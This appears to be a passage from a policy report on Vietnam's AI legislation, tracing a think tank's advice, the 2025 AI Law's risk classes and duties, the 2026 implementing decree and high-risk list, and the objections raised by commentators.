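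The roadmap's weakness is that it leaves the legal framework until last. Waiting that long may be safe for a search tool, but it is risky for one that influences verdicts, and Viettel's plans in 2023 already included helping to predict court decisions. If a judge relied on a wrong prediction while the tool was being tested, the defendant would suffer before any rules set out who was responsible. Courts need at least basic rules before they start testing.

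### What the government has done since

The government was pushing AI before the launch. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership, had adopted a resolution on science and digital transformation in December 2024. At the launch, Tran Anh Tu, an official of the Ministry of Science and Technology, said the ministry was revising the national AI strategy. He praised the report's insights, but no source credits the report with any of the later changes.

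The government has acted most on the rules. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the updated strategy treats AI as basic national infrastructure, like electricity, and comes with plans for a national ethics code. The AI Law has been in force since March 2026. Two months before it took effect, in *Hoàn thiện khung pháp lý về ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo*, Nguyễn (2026) still found shortcomings in the legal framework for AI in online public services.

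Progress on data is harder to judge. *Vietnam harnesses AI to transform public services* (Vietnam Economic News, 2025) reported that a national data centre near Hanoi, which was to store data from ministries and provinces, was due for completion by late 2025. However, storing data in one place does not make agencies share it, and Nguyễn and Vũ still described data as closed and scattered in September 2025. There has been clearer progress with legal documents. FPT, which sells AI to government agencies, reported in 2026 that more than 170,000 legal documents were available as structured data, and that a tool for drafting legislation had over 12,600 accounts in central and local government.

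The courts are also expanding their use of AI. They plan to work electronically nationwide by 2027 and to improve the judges' assistant, according to *2026*, an article in the Party newspaper Nhan Dan. The Ho Chi Minh City court was to start using AI in 2026 to research and decide cases. Nguyen Bien Thuy, a deputy chief justice, said that AI would not replace judges, but the article does not explain how the courts would check its influence on them. The court had also planned to open the assistant to the public by the end of 2025, but there is no confirmation that it did.

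There is less to report on staff training and funding. More than 50 AI training programmes existed by March 2025, and UNDP planned courses for leaders at the Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics, but no results have been found for either. Tilleke & Gibbins mention funding from a national technology fund and through vouchers for small firms, but it seems to be for companies rather than for agencies with tight budgets. UNDP's *AI could widen global inequalities*, published in December 2025, still listed skills, data and governance as gaps. UNDP's own AI helper for 15 common public services, already in development when UNDP announced AILA, was still a pilot.

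## Advice on Vietnam's AI legislation

IPS began advising on AI law when Vietnam had no statute on the subject. The National Assembly then passed two within six months. The first, the Digital Technology Industry Law of June 2025, contained a chapter on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The second, the Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), repealed that chapter on 1 March, so some of the institute's advice concerned provisions that were in force for only two months. No source found so far credits IPS with a clause in either law.

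### From the 2024 study to the 2025 roundtable

IPS's *Artificial Intelligence Policy in Vietnam* (2026) summarises a study the institute completed in 2024. The researchers assessed whether Vietnam had the infrastructure, data, skilled people and money to develop AI, and recommended ways to promote it while controlling its risks. They thought AI could help protect human rights as well as harm them. IPS published the summary on 11 January 2026, a month after the Assembly adopted the AI Law, so only the full report could have reached the drafters in time.

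The interest in human rights may come partly from Australia. Vietnam Investment Review's *Human-centred governance seen as key to AI development* (2025) describes an Australian–Vietnamese programme on responsible technology, running from 2023 to 2026 and covering AI governance and human rights online. An Australian diplomat named IPS as one of his government's partners in such work. The programme began before IPS published its first article on AI, in February 2024, so it may have drawn the institute into the subject before the study with UNDP did. No source shows that the programme paid for the 2024 study.

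At the November 2024 seminar on reliable AI, an official from the information ministry outlined the existing law, and Nguyen Lan Phuong spoke about AI policy and risk. Two legal academics discussed the data market and controlled trials, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Nguyen Duc Lam co-chaired the discussion.

According to IPS's *Seminar on "Developing and using reliable Artificial Intelligence"* (2024), the experts proposed a mix of binding rules, voluntary standards and detailed guidelines. They wanted the government to favour technical standards and codes of conduct so that regulation would not hold back innovation. They also called for clear risk levels, separate responsibilities for developers, implementers and users, and a full legal framework for collecting, sharing and securing data. IPS attributes these ideas to the experts as a group,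 but they resemble the co-regulation that Dong and Phuong recommended for online platforms two months earlier.

By April 2025 there was a bill to comment on. IPS held an online roundtable about the AI section of the draft Digital Technology Industry Law, and IPS's *AI regulations for Vietnam's rising era* (2025) reports what the main speakers advised:

- Martin Ebers, of Humboldt University in Germany, warned against copying the European Union's AI Act. He argued that Vietnam's rules should follow from its own needs and its capacity to enforce them.
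- Jeannie Paterson, of the University of Melbourne, recommended principles, technical guidelines and ethical codes, with closer oversight of systems that have large effects. She wanted regulators to consider a system's whole life cycle so that they could catch risks early.
- Tran Thanh Long, of the University of Warwick, drew on experience in the EU and Britain to warn that inconsistent or very strict rules could slow research.
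- Eunice Huang, who directs AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, asked for labelling rules that companies could technically meet. She also wanted each company's liability to reflect its role and what it was able to do.

Huang's requests were reasonable, but they would also suit Google. IPS's account names nobody who spoke for the people AI might harm, and the advice as a whole leaned towards light regulation. The Assembly passed the bill two months later. In *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, Le and Do describe the bill's AI provisions as a framework of principles, which is close to what Paterson had recommended. The government then drafted the replacement in less than three months.

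### The October 2025 paper on inclusive AI

IPS published *Strengthening AI and Data Governance Framework for Inclusive AI Development in Vietnam* (2025) on 14 October. Public consultation on the draft AI Law closed six days later, according to Nguyen and Do's *Vietnam's draft AI law*. The timing suggests that IPS wrote the paper for the law's drafters, though no submission to them has been found. IPS had laid the groundwork in June with a briefing paper, *Digital Technology & Vulnerable Groups* (2025), for which it consulted partner organisations.

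In the October paper, IPS gave more weight to the people affected by AI than the roundtable had. It called for a "rights-based governance framework" with four pillars to prevent discrimination and exclusion. In a hypothetical case, these pillars could impose requirements on a provincial agency that wanted to use AI to rank ethnic-minority households' applications for financial support.

- *Inclusivity standards and fairness assessments.* The agency would set a standard before it bought the system, such as a limit on how far groups may differ in wrongful rejections. Officials would then check a sample of applications by hand. If the system rejected 4% of eligible Tay households but 12% of eligible Hmong households, the agency would have to correct it before using it.
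- *Design with marginalized communities.* The agency would consult households about the criteria while it could still change them. They might explain, for instance, that official income records miss the food that families grow for themselves.
- *Digital literacy.* Applicants would learn how to apply online and challenge a ranking, and officials would learn when to distrust one.
- *Continuous monitoring.* The agency would repeat its checks after the launch, publish the results and give people somewhere to complain. A system that starts out fair can get worse when the applicants or the rules change.

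The fairness standard is probably the hardest part, because the agency has to decide what should be equal. Approving the same share of applicants from every group would be easy to check, but unfair if one group is much poorer than another. Comparing wrongful rejections makes more sense, but officials first have to establish which households were eligible. In its summary, IPS does not specify which measure to use or who would pay for the work.

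### What the AI Law requires

The Assembly adopted the AI Law on 10 December 2025. The official text, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), divides AI systems into three classes:

- *High-risk* systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or the interests and security of the country.
- *Medium-risk* systems could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or with material it made.
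- *Low-risk* systems are all the others.

The provider of an AI system, meaning whoever puts it on the market or into service under their own name, classifies its risk before use. If the risk is medium or high, the provider must keep a file on the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. A high-risk system also needs a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human supervision. An outside body must assess some high-risk systems, and providers may assess the rest themselves.

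MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* points out that providers may choose too low a class to avoid stricter oversight. The authorities can order them to reclassify a system or stop using it, but only if they notice the mistake. The mistake will be hard to notice when a provider wrongly chooses the lowest class, because the provider then doesn't have to notify anyone.

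The labelling rules apply to providers and to *deployers*, the organisations that use AI in their work. Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated audio, images and video. Deployers must tell the public when AI-generated material could mislead them about real events or people, and must visibly label imitations of a real person's face or voice. Text may need a notice but not a machine-readable mark, which is easy to remove by rewriting the text. This partly meets Huang's request.

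Article 7 prohibits using AI to break the law or infringe others' rights. It bans systems intended to cause serious harm by deceiving people with faked persons or events, to exploit vulnerable groups, or to spread fakes that could seriously endanger national security or public order. It also bans using data unlawfully, interfering with human control, and hiding information that the law requires companies to disclose.

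The law also keeps authority and responsibility with humans, so an official who uses an AI system's output remains responsible for the decision. Agencies must write an impact report on any high-risk system they run, and on any other system with a significant effect on human rights, social fairness or the public interest. They must publish the report, except for secrets and personal data. The law exempts AI used only for defence, national security or cryptography, so it may not cover some facial recognition by the police.

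The table compares these rules with the proposals from IPS and its events.

| Proposal | AI Law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels and defined responsibilities (seminar, 2024) | Three classes, with separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users | Matches |
| Preference for standards and codes over binding rules (seminar, 2024) | Binding duties for all classes; voluntary technical standards for medium and low risk | Differs |
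| Fairness assessments (paper, 2025) | A general ban on bias, and impact reports by agencies, but no test for comparing groups | Differs |
| Design with marginalized communities (paper, 2025) | Encouragement for AI that helps disabled, poor and ethnic-minority people, but no duty to consult them | Missing |
| Digital literacy (paper, 2025) | Basic AI and digital skills in the compulsory school curriculum; only a general promise for adults | Partly matches |
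| Continuous monitoring and public accountability (paper, 2025) | Regular inspection of high-risk systems and publication of some results | Partly matches |

The law differs most from a rights-based framework in the rights it gives individuals. Nong notes in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* that people have no express right to have a decision made with AI explained, to object to an automated decision, or to have a person review it. A household that the agency's system rejected could read a general report about the system, but could not use this law to demand the reasons for its rejection. Nong also criticises the law for placing ethical duties mainly on public bodies, since a private employer or bank can do similar damage.

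Paterson returned for a workshop that IPS and its parent association, VDCA, held eight days after the vote. She observed that Australia relied more on flexible guidance, while Vietnam had chosen concrete legal obligations. Vietnam had not followed the approach she recommended in April.

### The rules issued in 2026

The government issued the main implementing rules, Decree 142, on 30 April 2026, and they took effect the next day. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that a provider declares its classification online and automatically receives an identification code. Providers and deployers must report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours and other serious incidents within five working days. The decree may exempt some internal systems and office tools from the two higher classes. In early June, more than three months after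 the law took effect, the ministry still had not opened the portal for classification declarations.

The prime minister's Decision 33, which lists the high-risk systems, came out on 30 June and took effect on 15 August. According to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026), the list contains 46 systems, of which 31 concern transport, such as vehicles that drive without human oversight. Seven concern ethnic and religious affairs, three education, two healthcare, two banking and one the courts. Existing systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are in education, healthcare or banking.

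The agency in the example would face the strictest rules, because the list includes systems that rank applications for benefits under ethnic policies. Thuy Dung (2026) reports in *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* that the list also includes AI that approves or rejects registrations in ethnic and religious affairs. Listing such systems places conditions on their use but does not forbid it, even though a wrong decision could affect someone's freedom of religion.

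The list's only entry for the courts is large-scale biometric identification in civil cases. It leaves out the judges' virtual assistant and a tool for predicting verdicts, which its developer Viettel had planned. The EU treats AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk. Vietnamese judges still have to make the decisions themselves, but without a conformity assessment, nobody has to check whether the assistant gives them good information. The list also leaves out recruitment, which Nong had expected to count as high-risk.

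### Lam's comments and the objections

The only comments found from IPS on the finished law are by its advisor, Nguyen Duc Lam. He spoke for himself, and nothing shows whether Dong agrees with him. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) quotes Lam on the liability of users, support for small firms, and updates to the high-risk criteria.

Lam said that the user, not OpenAI, would be responsible for "toxic content" made with ChatGPT, as long as any deepfakes were correctly labelled. Toxic content covers scams, immoral material and anti-state content. Dong and Phuong had similarly opposed making online platforms automatically liable for what users posted. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, thought AI companies could be held liable for unintended consequences. He added that the law would prohibit systems capable of making sexual images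 of people without their consent.

The wording of Article 7 supports Lam on this point, because it bans systems made or supplied *for the purpose* of doing harm, and a general chatbot has other purposes. Officials could still interpret a company's purpose broadly, and no court ruling on the question has been found.

Under Article 29, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate victims even if everyone followed the rules, although Rohit Kumar, who runs a company that helps others comply with AI rules, described Vietnam's approach as based on fault. The exceptions include unavoidable events and harm that victims deliberately caused themselves. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to this. A small clinic that buys a surgical robot therefore needs such an agreement, but may have little power to negotiate one.

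Local technology companies worried that the high-risk rules would bring delays and paperwork, especially for start-ups. Lam urged them to consider the law's support measures too. The law provides for subsidised conformity assessments, free templates and training, and vouchers for computing power, and it creates a national AI fund. This support could make up for much of the extra work, but the law sets no amounts, so its value depends on later budgets.

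Lam also said the prime minister would issue updated high-risk criteria every year. The law sets no such interval, so Lam may have been referring to the draft rules. He said the drafters had deliberately kept the law broad so it could keep up with changes in AI, but added, "whether we can actually catch up is another matter." His doubt was justified, since the first list came four months after the law took effect.

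Industry objected mainly to the speed. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that it had too little time to analyse the draft or give useful comments. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, wanted existing systems to have longer than the allotted 12 to 18 months to comply. The late list and the unopened portal support their complaint, because companies had to prepare for duties that the government had not yet defined, though these groups would probably have asked for more time anyway. A longer consultation might also have helped IPS, which had published its own proposals only days before the deadline.

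The lawyers Thu Minh Le and Alex Do raised a more serious objection, that the prohibitions were intentionally broad and gave local authorities extensive powers to interpret them. Lam's reason for a broad law is good for the list of high-risk uses, which the government can revise as technology changes. It is much weaker for prohibitions, because people need to know in advance what is illegal. In December 2025 a Vietnamese court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in his absence to 17 years in prison for material against the state, and the indictment cited deepfakes of Party and government leaders. In such a case, correct labels might protect the company that supplied the AI but would not protect the user. IPS does not discuss this danger in its published summaries, and Lam does not address it in the comments Le quotes.

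### Dong's own views

Dong has said little in public about AI regulation. IPS's *Policy for promoting responsible AI in Vietnam* (2024) credits him with the definition of responsible AI that IPS published in February 2024. Of the three fields he gave as examples (education, labour and the environment), only education is on the government's high-risk list. In March 2025 he spoke about how agencies should choose and introduce AI. Vietnam Investment Review's report on the December workshop does not quote him.

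Searches found no statement by Dong on the AI Law or on the risks of more advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help people make weapons. He may have discussed these subjects in Vietnamese or in private consultations. IPS's published summaries focus on discrimination, exclusion, privacy and other human rights issues. The AI Law requires human control over AI systems and bans people from disabling that control. But it mentions general-purpose models only as a technology for the state to develop, and sets no separate safety duties for the companies that build the most capable ones.
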